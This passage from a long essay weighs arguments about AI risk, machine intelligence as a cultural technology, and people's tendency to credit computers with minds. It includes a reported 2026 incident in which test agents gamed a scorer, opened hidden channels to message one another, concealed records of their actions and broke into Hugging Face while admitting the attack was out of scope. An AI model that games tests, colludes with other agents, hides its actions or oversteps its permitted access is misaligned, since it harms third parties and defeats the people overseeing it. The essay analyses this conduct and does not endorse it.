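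Several other thinkers whom Edge invited to comment also doubted the danger. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that those who worried seemed to offer only an extrapolation from Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought they were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, since being intelligent is not the same as wanting something. MIRI replied that its case rested on neither Moore's law nor such a psychology. It expected human-level AI later than leading AI researchers did, whose median estimate in a recent survey was an even chance by 2050. It agreed with Pinker that intelligence does not imply any particular goal, but feared machines because, as Bostrom argues, resources and self-protection are useful for almost any goal.

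Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thought many of the contributors were answering bad arguments and ignoring better ones. He was concerned about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that people have specified badly, as King Midas did with his wish. A system whose objective depends on only a few of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Russell also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The episode shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but as Russell said, it does not prove that AI will end in disaster.

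These replies have little to do with the translators, and Russell's doesn't need to address them. A machine that learned to plan entirely from human plans could still pursue the wrong objective. Companies could also owe translators a good deal of money even if what Russell worries about never happened.

### Work that people had already divided up

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli places the complaint about hidden workers in a longer history. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) writes that the 2023 book *The Eye of the Master* interprets AI mostly through a labour theory of automation. In this theory, people first divide a piece of work among themselves, and engineers then design machines around that division.

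In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group broke them down into simple steps, and several dozen people with little mathematical training did the additions and subtractions. When Charles Babbage later designed an engine to calculate tables, he was mechanising the work of this last group. He could do this without knowing how mathematicians think, because de Prony had already organised the job so that most of the workers only had to add and subtract.

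In an earlier essay for the art journal e-flux, Pasquinelli calls machine intelligence "sociomorphic", meaning that it takes its form from society and not from an individual mind. The essay opens with a remark by the historian Simon Schaffer that machines could look intelligent only once the workers running them were out of sight. Today's unseen workers include people paid very little to label pictures so that a network can learn to recognise what they show. Collins quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell, who says that the performance of such a system "appears human because it is human!"

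Pasquinelli also writes that machine intelligence "will never be autonomous from humankind". If this means that machines will keep serving planners, marketers and financiers, it is a forecast about the economy that could hold even if machines became very capable. The labour theory suggests that machines will take over only work that people have already organised, which is easier to test.

Protein structure is a difficult case for this theory. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned from structures that laboratories had spent about 50 years working out, and it would have been impossible without them. But those laboratories measured the structures with X-rays and other instruments. Nobody could reliably work out a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks alone, so the program could not have copied that ability from the people who supplied its data.

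### What the user adds

The sociologist Harry Collins, who predicted that computers would not mimic people until they were embedded in social life, looks for the missing human contribution in what the user does. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argues that a machine can mimic us if we "help it out, or overlook its mistakes", and applies this to the pocket calculator.

Suppose someone who is 69 inches tall wants to know their height in centimetres. They multiply 69 by 2.54, the number of centimetres in an inch, and the calculator displays 175.26, but they tell people they are 175 centimetres tall. The last digit stands for a tenth of a millimetre, and giving a person's height that precisely would sound odd, partly because people shrink by more than that during a day. An engineer cutting a 69-inch steel rod might want the decimals. The calculator does the multiplication, but the user knows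 what the number is for and repairs the answer accordingly, usually without noticing, and then says that the calculator converted the height.

A programmer could make a calculator round off heights, but Collins argues that it would then need another rule for rods, and others for recipes and running tracks. People's knowledge of when to round, he argues, is not a list of rules but something they pick up by living among other people who measure things. This was a good objection to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders tried to write such knowledge down. It is weaker now, because a language model asked to convert a person's height will usually answer "about 175 cm". The model has learned the convention from how people write about heights, without anyone giving it the rule.

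Users still repair much of what machines produce, and researchers can measure how much by taking that repair away. The METR study came close to doing this when software maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed automatic tests. The programs ran, but someone who knew the project would have had to fix them before using them. Lanier noticed a related habit among users of recommendation services. They accept a film suggestion as intelligent because they cannot know what they would have chosen without it. On Netflix in 2014, the suggestions also distracted users from how few films there were to stream.

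Collins has also proposed tests that do not depend on the user's help. In Richards's interview *Artifictional Intelligence*, named after Collins's 2018 book, Collins suggests asking Google Translate to put two sentences into French. One says that a trophy would not fit into a suitcase because it was too big, and the other replaces "big" with "small". The French pronoun has to be masculine if "it" is the trophy and feminine if it is the suitcase, so translating both sentences correctly requires some idea of how trophies and suitcases behave. Google Translate treated "it" as the trophy both times, which made the second translation wrong. Collins called such tests "disenchantment devices" and said he could not foresee a machine passing a really demanding conversation test by 2029.

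Language models now usually solve the trophy and suitcase problem, although nobody has brought them up in a society. A critic can always ask for a harder test, but a forecast is of little use if it changes whenever a machine passes. In the 2024 paper, Collins instead admits that machines' handling of language has improved startlingly, and tries to specify exactly what they still lack.

The explanation relies on three stages of human upbringing. In the first, a family teaches a child its spoken language and basic moral ideas. School then adds written language and more technical concepts, and a profession or university adds specialist skills. According to Collins, a language model starts most of the way through the second stage. It has missed the period when parents consistently call the same object by the same name, and Collins speculates that this is how children first get the idea that some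 statements are true. The model is instead trained on internet text that contains every kind of opinion. It becomes fluent because nearly everyone who writes there is fluent, but it has no reliable way to tell which of them are right. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books, but one did not seem to exist and two were by other people.

Collins's argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. He imagines a newborn with a miraculous ability to read who is given the internet instead of a family. The baby would be conscious but would still form no stable picture of the world, because it had no upbringing. Collins allows that machines might one day get the equivalent of an upbringing. He also holds that a great deal can be learned through talk alone. Collins, a sociologist, has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed a test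 in which he had to answer questions as if he were a physicist. It is therefore hard to say in advance how much a machine could learn from immersion in a community's language.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientists learn face to face what *not* to read, and that language models have had no such training. Collins and colleagues told several models that the LIGO detectors had found a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked for a paper on the discovery. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that such a heavy pair would give off gravitational waves too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

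This failure is telling, but the prompt asked the models to write up the finding, not to check it. They may have lacked the knowledge, or had it and followed instructions. Asking them directly whether anything was wrong would help show which. Collins and colleagues concede that writing such prompts took a lot of expertise, so the failure is perhaps not very surprising.

### Large models as cultural technologies

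The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make a more general claim in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print and internet search were before them, and that people should stop thinking of the models as intelligent agents.

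The article also compares large models with markets and bureaucracies. A baker who sees the price of flour rise does not need to know about the harvest, the cost of diesel or a strike at the docks, because the price sums these up in one number. That number is useful because it leaves out nearly everything, but it can mislead for the same reason, for instance when it leaves out the damage done by carbon emissions. Large models similarly compress vast amounts of text and images, with losses, into something people can work with. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

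An agent, by contrast, perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds new models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system might do all this one day, since human brains do. But they deny that "scaling", giving present designs more data and computing power, will turn large models into such a system. Their position is compatible with most of Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers allows that success could take centuries and does not say which method will achieve it. But it contradicts people who expect bigger versions of current models to produce AGI soon.

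Writing alone, Shalizi goes further in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), describing language models as probability models of text. Given a prompt, a model draws a continuation from the range of text that tends to follow such a beginning. Shalizi writes that these models do not reason or plan, and do not have goals even in the way a thermostat does. Shalizi thinks worrying that one of them will become an uncontrollable general intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library card catalogue going feral.

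In the same essay, Shalizi retells a story that is awkward for this view. In January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written a program for proving theorems of logic, but their computer had not arrived. So Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students, gave each of them a card with one part of the program, and had them run it by hand. They proved the theorems, although the children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, were only following the instructions on their cards. Shalizi uses the story to show how alike an organisation and an information-processing system can be. But it also shows that a whole can do what none of its parts understands, so finding only simple operations inside a language model does not settle what the model can do.

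The thesis's clearest prediction is that models will be most accurate on situations that are common in their training data and least accurate on rare or entirely new ones. Farrell and Shalizi repeated this prediction in the Knight Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), explaining that fitting a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in unusual cases in exchange for better results in common ones. The prediction is well founded, but it compares a model's performance on new problems with the same model's performance on familiar ones. A model could do its worst on new problems and still do better on them than people. The 2026 proofs of open mathematical problems, which a later section examines, bear on this possibility.

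Farrell and Shalizi also predict that neither today's leading models nor their near descendants will be systematically better than groups of people at the trade-offs officials have to make. During the Second World War, for example, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and there is no formula for how many refrigerators a lorry is worth. Without a measure of success, they argue, a machine has nothing to optimise. But without a measure it is also hard to show that the machine has done worse. The comparison would have to rely on people's judgement, perhaps by having experienced officials compare decisions without knowing who or what had made them.

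They have a practical reason for insisting on this. Shortly after Donald Trump won a second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project for cutting the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

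Farrell has acknowledged that the models have improved. An August 2025 post, quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), says they had "certainly improved on various metrics" in the five months since the *Science* article, but adds that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down talk of AGI. The 2026 paper still calls it a category error to think that large models are becoming self-motivated agents. That October, Farrell republished a book review in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026) that distinguishes AI as a working technology from AI as a set of much older dreams.

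The claim that models do not plan has held up less well, at least if "planning" has its ordinary meaning. Models now complete some of METR's longest tasks, which seems to require keeping track of a goal through many steps. Shalizi could answer that the model only produces the kind of text an agent would produce. But when that text consists of commands and a computer carries them out, the effects are the same whether or not the model is planning, and Chalmers's argument depends only on effects.

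### Dependence on culture, and learning without examples

Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that people depend on culture too, and suggest that the capacity to learn from others is the secret of our species' success. Collins holds that human intelligence belongs first to societies. Isaac Newton did not invent arithmetic, Latin or the telescope, but most people still credit him with the theory of gravity. If relying on inherited knowledge meant that an ability was not really one's own, people would have hardly any abilities of their own.

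So dependence on culture cannot be what separates people from machines. Farrell and colleagues answer that people also add to what they inherit. Without innovation, they write, "there would be no point to imitation". That seems right, and it moves the dispute to whether machines can add anything. Their article is less discouraging on this point than its thesis suggests, because they say that large models might find patterns across the whole of human knowledge that no single person could see. A system that often did this would be making discoveries, and comparing it to a library would not be very reassuring.

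Their view of culture also complicates the objection to Bostrom's premise about power. That objection holds that people owe their dominance to shared knowledge and institutions. If so, a machine that has absorbed more of this knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime has acquired part of what made people powerful, though it would still lack the institutions unless people let it into theirs.

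Some machines have learned without human examples. DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, on games between strong human players. The next year it built AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, starting with random moves, and adjusted its network towards whatever led to wins. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but played worse. A more general version, AlphaZero, then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way, and within hours was stronger than the best chess program of the time.

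This disproves any version of the view that says a machine can only repeat what people have done. In Go, human examples turned out to be a limitation. People still invented the game, designed the learning method and paid for the electricity, but none of them had the skill the program acquired.

Collins accepts that such systems are the undisputed champions, but only at games with "exhaustively defined rules". AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules always determined who had won, and most of life has no rules that settle the result. Collins also knows that it is risky to be too confident about what machines cannot do. Hubert Dreyfus thought that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess because it could not calculate to the end of the game, but it only had to calculate a little further ahead than he expected.

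A computer can check some serious work, such as a formal proof or a program that must pass tests, and AI companies now use such checks to train language models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned from human text and trained it further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without giving it worked solutions to copy. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. A model like this starts from human culture but also learns from its own successes and failures, which the comparison with a card catalogue leaves out. Shalizi concedes in a footnote that developers can deliberately train a model to depart from the patterns of its source texts, and thinks the possibilities are huge.

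Translation, the case Lanier began with, is much harder to train in this way. There are no rules for deciding whether a joke still works in French. The only way to find out is to try it on people who speak French, so a translation program will still need people to judge its work even if it no longer needs their translations as examples.

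## Why people credit computers with minds and intentions

People readily credit machines with minds, just as they repair a calculator's answers without noticing. They say that a program thinks, wants or has decided something, and some critics suspect that fear of superintelligence starts from this habit. Psychologists have studied the habit for more than 80 years, and their experiments suggest that it takes very little to trigger it, so people's impressions of a machine are poor evidence about the machine. But the goals premise requires only that predictions based on a machine's goals be accurate, and people who see purposes too readily may still be right about some of them.

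### Shapes that chase and hide

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, of Smith College, described an experiment with a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. They showed the film to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people. In a common version, the large triangle fought the small one and chased the disc around a house. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 students what kind of person each shape was, and these students tended to describe the large triangle as aggressive.

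The students were partly right. A student who saw a chase was noticing a pattern that the film-makers had created by moving cut-out shapes a little at a time. "The triangle chased the disc into the house" is also much shorter than a list of positions. If the students meant it literally, their mistake was to think that the purposes belonged to the triangle.

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people understand unfamiliar things by analogy with themselves, because knowledge about themselves comes to mind most easily. People do this more, they argued, when they lack company or need to predict something they do not understand. Waytz and colleagues later found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer seemed to have its own beliefs and desires. This is a reason to treat reports of AI misbehaviour with care, since people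 are especially likely to see a mind in a machine that has just surprised them.

### How ELIZA answered

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, and used a pattern attached to that keyword to split the sentence into pieces. Another rule then put some of the pieces into a stock reply.

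In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the user types "It seems that you hate me." This fits the pattern of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The program inserts the text between "you" and "me", here "hate", into a prepared question and prints "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule would work just as well with a made-up verb. Other keywords triggered a complete sentence. In Bender's example, the program could respond to "everybody" by asking whom in particular the user was thinking of. If it found no keyword, it could print something like "Please go on" or return to an earlier remark.

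Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules for ELIZA imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's statements back. When a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist is ignorant of boats. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, so they supplied the knowledge that the program lacked.

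The reception alarmed Weizenbaum. Some psychiatrists thought such a program could develop into an automatic form of therapy. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

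The story about the secretary suggests that knowing something is a program does not stop a person from responding to it as if it were somebody. Weizenbaum had hoped otherwise, writing in 1966 that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains its workings plainly enough. The story is weak evidence of delusion, though, because people also want privacy when they write a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

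Researchers now call the tendency to read understanding into fluent text the ELIZA effect. The effect is a good reason not to judge a language model by how it talks. It is less relevant when a model repairs faulty software, because whether the software runs does not depend on the reader's interpretation.

### Being polite to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford looked for the same habit in people's behaviour. People rate an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks them about it than when someone else does. Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested whether this also happens with computers. They had 30 participants do a task with a computer and then evaluate its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave more favourable ratings, and their answers varied less. A second study, also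 with 30 people, had the same result with computers that used voices.

Nass thought that participants were applying social rules without reflection. He did not conclude that they believed a computer had feelings, which people in such studies typically denied. If he was right, politeness to a chatbot is weak evidence of what its user believes.

Evelien Heyselaar repeated an early version of this work with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that the effect had not appeared. She suggested that people may treat only new technology this way, and that desktop computers have become too familiar. The original effect may also have been small or absent, since the study had only 30 people in three groups. One failed replication is not enough to decide between these explanations, and it is weak evidence about chatbots, which imitate conversation much more closely than a 1990s desktop program did.

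### What people think chatbots feel

In a survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had 300 people in the United States rate ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience on a scale from 1 to 100. About a third gave the lowest possible rating, and the other 67 per cent allowed at least some possibility that it had experiences. Because the 67 per cent includes everyone who gave a rating above 1, it is not a count of people who believe ChatGPT has experiences. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings, but the survey does not show that using it changed their minds, since people who already find it lifelike may use it more.

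A 2025 experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause. The 1,101 participants talked with a chatbot that behaved in either a more or a less human-like way, and those who got the more human-like version were more likely to perceive it as human-like. The researchers also used simulated conversations to measure 14 such behaviours in leading models. The models behaved similarly, often expressing empathy and referring to themselves as "I". Most of the behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges, so a test with a single question would miss them. The ELIZA effect therefore depends partly on design, because developers can raise or lower the chance that users will see a person in their product.

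People who see a mind in a chatbot do not always trust it. In another 2025 study, Colombatto, Fleming and the philosopher Jonathan Birch asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental states, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence followed the advice more, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, followed it somewhat less. Critics usually call both anthropomorphism, but a user who thinks a chatbot is clever may behave quite differently from one who thinks it is sad.

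### Naming programs after mental acts

AI researchers are prone to the habit too. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A programmer who calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott recommended calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it does some of what understanding involves. As an example of the harm, he said the name of the General Problem Solver, an early puzzle-solving program by Newell, Simon and a colleague, had caused needless excitement.

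Under McDermott's rule, researchers can use mental words for a program if they have evidence to support them. A researcher who shows that G0034 answers hard questions about a text, including questions nobody prepared it for, has some claim to use the program's old name.

In January 2026 Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie advised everyone who talks about AI to avoid wording that makes programs sound like thinking beings, and to describe what a system does and what people do with it. Often this has no drawback. "ChatGPT listed a book that does not exist" is clearer than "ChatGPT hallucinated a book", and it doesn't liken the program to a sick person.

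It is less clear how much harm the wording does. Inie and Bender tested this with two colleagues in 2024 by giving 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, with or without human-like wording. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions, and the kind of product mattered more than the wording. Reading two short descriptions influences people much less than months of conversation with a chatbot, so the result does not refute the advice, but it suggests that changing a few verbs will not by itself change what people trust.

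### Dennett's intentional stance

Some verbs that attribute intentions to computers have no good replacement. A chess player about to lose a bishop may say that the computer is trying to open a line to the king. A description of the program's calculations would be more accurate, but it would not help the player during the game.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example of a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting a system. Someone taking the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to the system's parts, which would take far too long for a chess computer. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes the system will work as its makers designed it to, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose,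 and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. This works well for an opponent playing a good chess program, who looks for the best move and expects the program to make it.

Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers disagree because his account seems to leave out understanding or experience. The argument for superintelligence relies only on the predictions, not on his conclusion about belief.

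The intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals, is useful only if it predicts something that a simpler description would miss. Dennett pointed out that one could say a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but this predicts only that the lectern will not move, which we already knew. The stance adds little for ELIZA either. Someone who took the program for a sympathetic listener would expect bad news to worry it, whereas someone who knew its rules could predict each reply exactly.

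### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, able to issue commands and continue a task by themselves. During the test, hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), said the technology had "apparently decided on its own" to target the company. Newport collected similar coverage in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, including a line from The Hill about agents that "went rogue".

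The fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had discovered a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

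The trouble started mainly with tasks that no agent could complete in the permitted way. Wijk and colleagues describe what followed almost entirely in terms of the agents' aims. In their account, agents with impossible tasks still wanted a passing score, so they looked for general ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to find legitimate solutions. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own results, because the information would help other agents. Agents recognised that the attack was outside the task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

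The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio rejects much of this language in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests. He argues that OpenAI switched off the safety mechanisms, gave the models tasks with no answer and no way to quit, left them a route to the internet, and failed to monitor them. He thinks "1,200 agents" sounds like a crowd of independent systems when it mostly means one model run 1,200 times. He calls the result a "stochastic flock", a reference to the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns in text without understanding them.

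Salvaggio also explains the behaviour without attributing aims to the models. When developers train models on problems with checkable answers, the training favours words such as "perhaps", which keep more continuations open than "nope" does, and a model that writes for longer has more chances to reach a reward. Given an impossible task, such a model keeps producing text that resembles the start of a solution. "The language does not emerge from that reasoning, it is the reasoning," Salvaggio writes. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) recommends the essay to readers who have heard that the models escaped.

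The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper on stochastic parrots, has compared the incident with a collapsing bridge. When a bridge falls, investigators examine the design, the materials and the inspections, and nobody wonders what the bridge was after. In an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, which Eastmoney republished in October 2026, Gebru said that OpenAI had trained models to exploit flaws, tested them on it, and seen them do what they were trained to do. With proper isolation they would not have had that kind of internet access. (Gebru also thinks that talk of doom distracts from present harms, a charge that a later section examines.)

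The two sides agree more than their word choices suggest. Wijk and colleagues also blame the impossible tasks, and they report a researcher's remark that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the messages. Salvaggio concedes that nobody told the models to hack Hugging Face.

But some of the critics' factual claims are too strong. Salvaggio writes that OpenAI turned off all of the safety mechanisms. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had disabled filters meant to catch dangerous hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. Neither that model nor the internal prototype behind the other 95 per cent was a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with whatever a user asks. Gebru may well be right that the models did what they were trained to do, but they did not follow their instructions,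 which allowed one specified route to a solution and warned that any other would fail. In one passage that Salvaggio himself quotes, an agent acknowledges that the attack is "outside intended scope" and then decides to continue because the task is impossible and "peers" are doing it.

The bridge comparison is weakest here. A bridge does not look for another way to fall when someone has blocked the first one.

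The investigators' evidence has limits too. They could not run the prototype themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. Gebru doubts METR's independence because of its funders and social ties, and would have preferred experienced security specialists. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and found that its analysis often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. They warn that this may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. This problem bears more directly on the dispute over language, because some of the attribution of agency may have come from another language model.

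### What talk of goals predicted

Several specialists who dislike the word "rogue" still describe the incident in terms of goals. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* cites experts who say the models were pursuing a goal people had given them, in ways nobody had anticipated. A Scientific American account, which quotes Alan Woodward denying that the agent was "running amok", describes the agent as aggressively pursuing a benchmark. These writers object to the suggestion of rebellion or malice, but they still treat the agents' actions as means to an end because the events are hard to make sense of otherwise.

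An episode in Wijk and colleagues' account shows why people credit computers with minds and intentions. Within hours, the agents worked out answers that would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer, as far as the investigators understand it, checked only the answer. But the agents had read a paper about the test and expected a second check on how they had found each answer, so they spent days trying to get past this nonexistent check. Someone who knew only how OpenAI scored the test and that the agents were after a high score would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop. Predicting what they did also requires knowing that they were mistaken about the scorer.

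Psychologists use the same kind of case to test whether young children understand other minds. A child who understands that people act on their beliefs will expect someone to look for a toy where that person left it, even if somebody else has since moved it. Salvaggio could reply that "believed" is only shorthand for sentences about the scorer appearing in the agents' text and affecting the text that followed. That describes the mechanism fairly, but the shorthand is useful because it lets an observer say in one sentence what thousands of different commands had in common.

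One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, though it was not a main coordinator of the attack. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs used in its own test, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack after its helpers found no such connection. Crediting the agent with a goal explains this loss of interest, while a tendency to keep producing promising text does not obviously predict it.

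Salvaggio's account does better elsewhere. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Such ready agreement would be surprising among 533 people with separate upbringings, but it is much less surprising among copies of one or two models. The agents also tried to disguise the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. A human cheat would probably have realised that a scorer able to read the whole record could read both. Anyone who predicts an agent's behaviour by imagining a person in its position will get such cases wrong.

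When agents are copies of the same model, it is also hard to know what one is praising or blaming. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* at the forum LessWrong wanted the investigators to name an agent that had recognised the attack as malicious and had not taken part, so that people could honour it. Another replied that examples of virtue help people behave well and might help models too. But if the agent that refused was a copy of the model that attacked, its refusal shows only that the model sometimes refuses. Knowing how often it refuses would be more informative.

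Explaining events afterwards is also much easier than predicting them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her personal account of the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and described the attack as a "major warning shot". People who had long worried about machines with badly specified goals expected something like this, but they did not expect some agents to recruit others and persuade them to give up their own scores. A fairer test would give two groups of forecasters the first day's records and ask them what would happen next. One group would also get an account of the agents' aims, and the other an account of the agents' training. Forecasters who had both accounts might well do best.

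The incident is relevant to the goals premise because it is evidence that a current system can persistently pursue a goal, in this case a good mark in a test, by means its makers did not want and without any ill will towards people. An experiment that combines training in hacking with impossible tasks is not a good guide to how often agents behave like this.

### Who answers for an agent

Many critics object to agent language mainly because it seems to excuse someone, and less because it leads to poor predictions. Gebru told The Markup that such language lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Ahmed (2026) makes the same complaint about the words "escape" and "hallucinate" in *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune. He quotes Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering". Designers, deployers, business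 customers and users can each blame one of the others, and a machine that seems to act for itself gives them something else to blame.

Some evidence supports this worry. In three studies published in 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people who saw more of a human-like mind in an AI system blamed it more when something went wrong. But people can blame a machine more without blaming its maker less.

The law does not generally excuse people from responsibility for harm because someone or something else caused it. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even though employees have minds and intentions. A person who keeps a dog known to bite cannot escape liability by saying that the dog decided to bite. Dennett, a leading defender of attributing beliefs to machines, argued in a 2023 Atlantic essay that companies should face severe penalties for making "counterfeit people",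 programs that pass for human beings.

Saying that a model has goals can even strengthen the case against a company. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, explains that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers have trained them not to. If this is reliably true, OpenAI could have known it too and should have prepared for agents that would look for ways around the test. Calling the agents "rogue" instead implies that no one could reasonably have expected what they did, which makes the break-in sound more like bad luck.

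A court deciding whether the attack was foreseeable would need to know how such agents behave when they cannot complete a task and what precautions OpenAI took. On the second point, Salvaggio's complaint about where people direct their attention has some merit. Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could investigate the agents' reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, which OpenAI investigated itself.

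## Superintelligence as a cultural myth

The habit of seeing minds in machines helps explain how people react to a chatbot they are using, but it explains less about how they view superintelligence, which they have only heard about. Some scholars of media and technology therefore study the expectation of thinking machines as a myth, meaning a shared story that may well be true.

Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, follow the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, who wrote that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". A myth lives as long as people keep telling it and acting on it. They also adopt the sociologist David Bloor's principle that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause, which he called symmetry. A historian following this principle would explain the Victorians' faith in the telegraph the same way as their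 faith in phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, and would not use the fact that only the telegraph worked as part of the explanation.

The rule stops historians from assuming that only mistaken beliefs need explaining. But a researcher who sets aside whether a belief is true cannot then conclude that it is true or false, so calling superintelligence a myth in this sense leaves open whether it will arrive.

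### Thinking machines in popular science magazines

The historian Dianne Martin had blamed journalists for the 1950s image of the computer as an awesome electronic brain, and credited computer scientists with trying to correct it. Natale and Ballatore doubted this. They studied articles published in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from 1950 to 1975, because AI researchers wrote in these magazines for scientists and engineers in other fields. From about 1,240 articles in the first and 600 in the second, they chose roughly 100 each for close reading.

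They found three recurring patterns. One was that writers borrowed words from other fields, especially those that study people and animals. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that engineers had unknowingly copied their own brains when they designed computers. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch.

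Writers also moved quickly from describing what machines could do to predicting what they would do later. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help to cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be described as an error in a feedback system. In 1964 a contributor named Glanville had no doubt that within 20 years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of a city.

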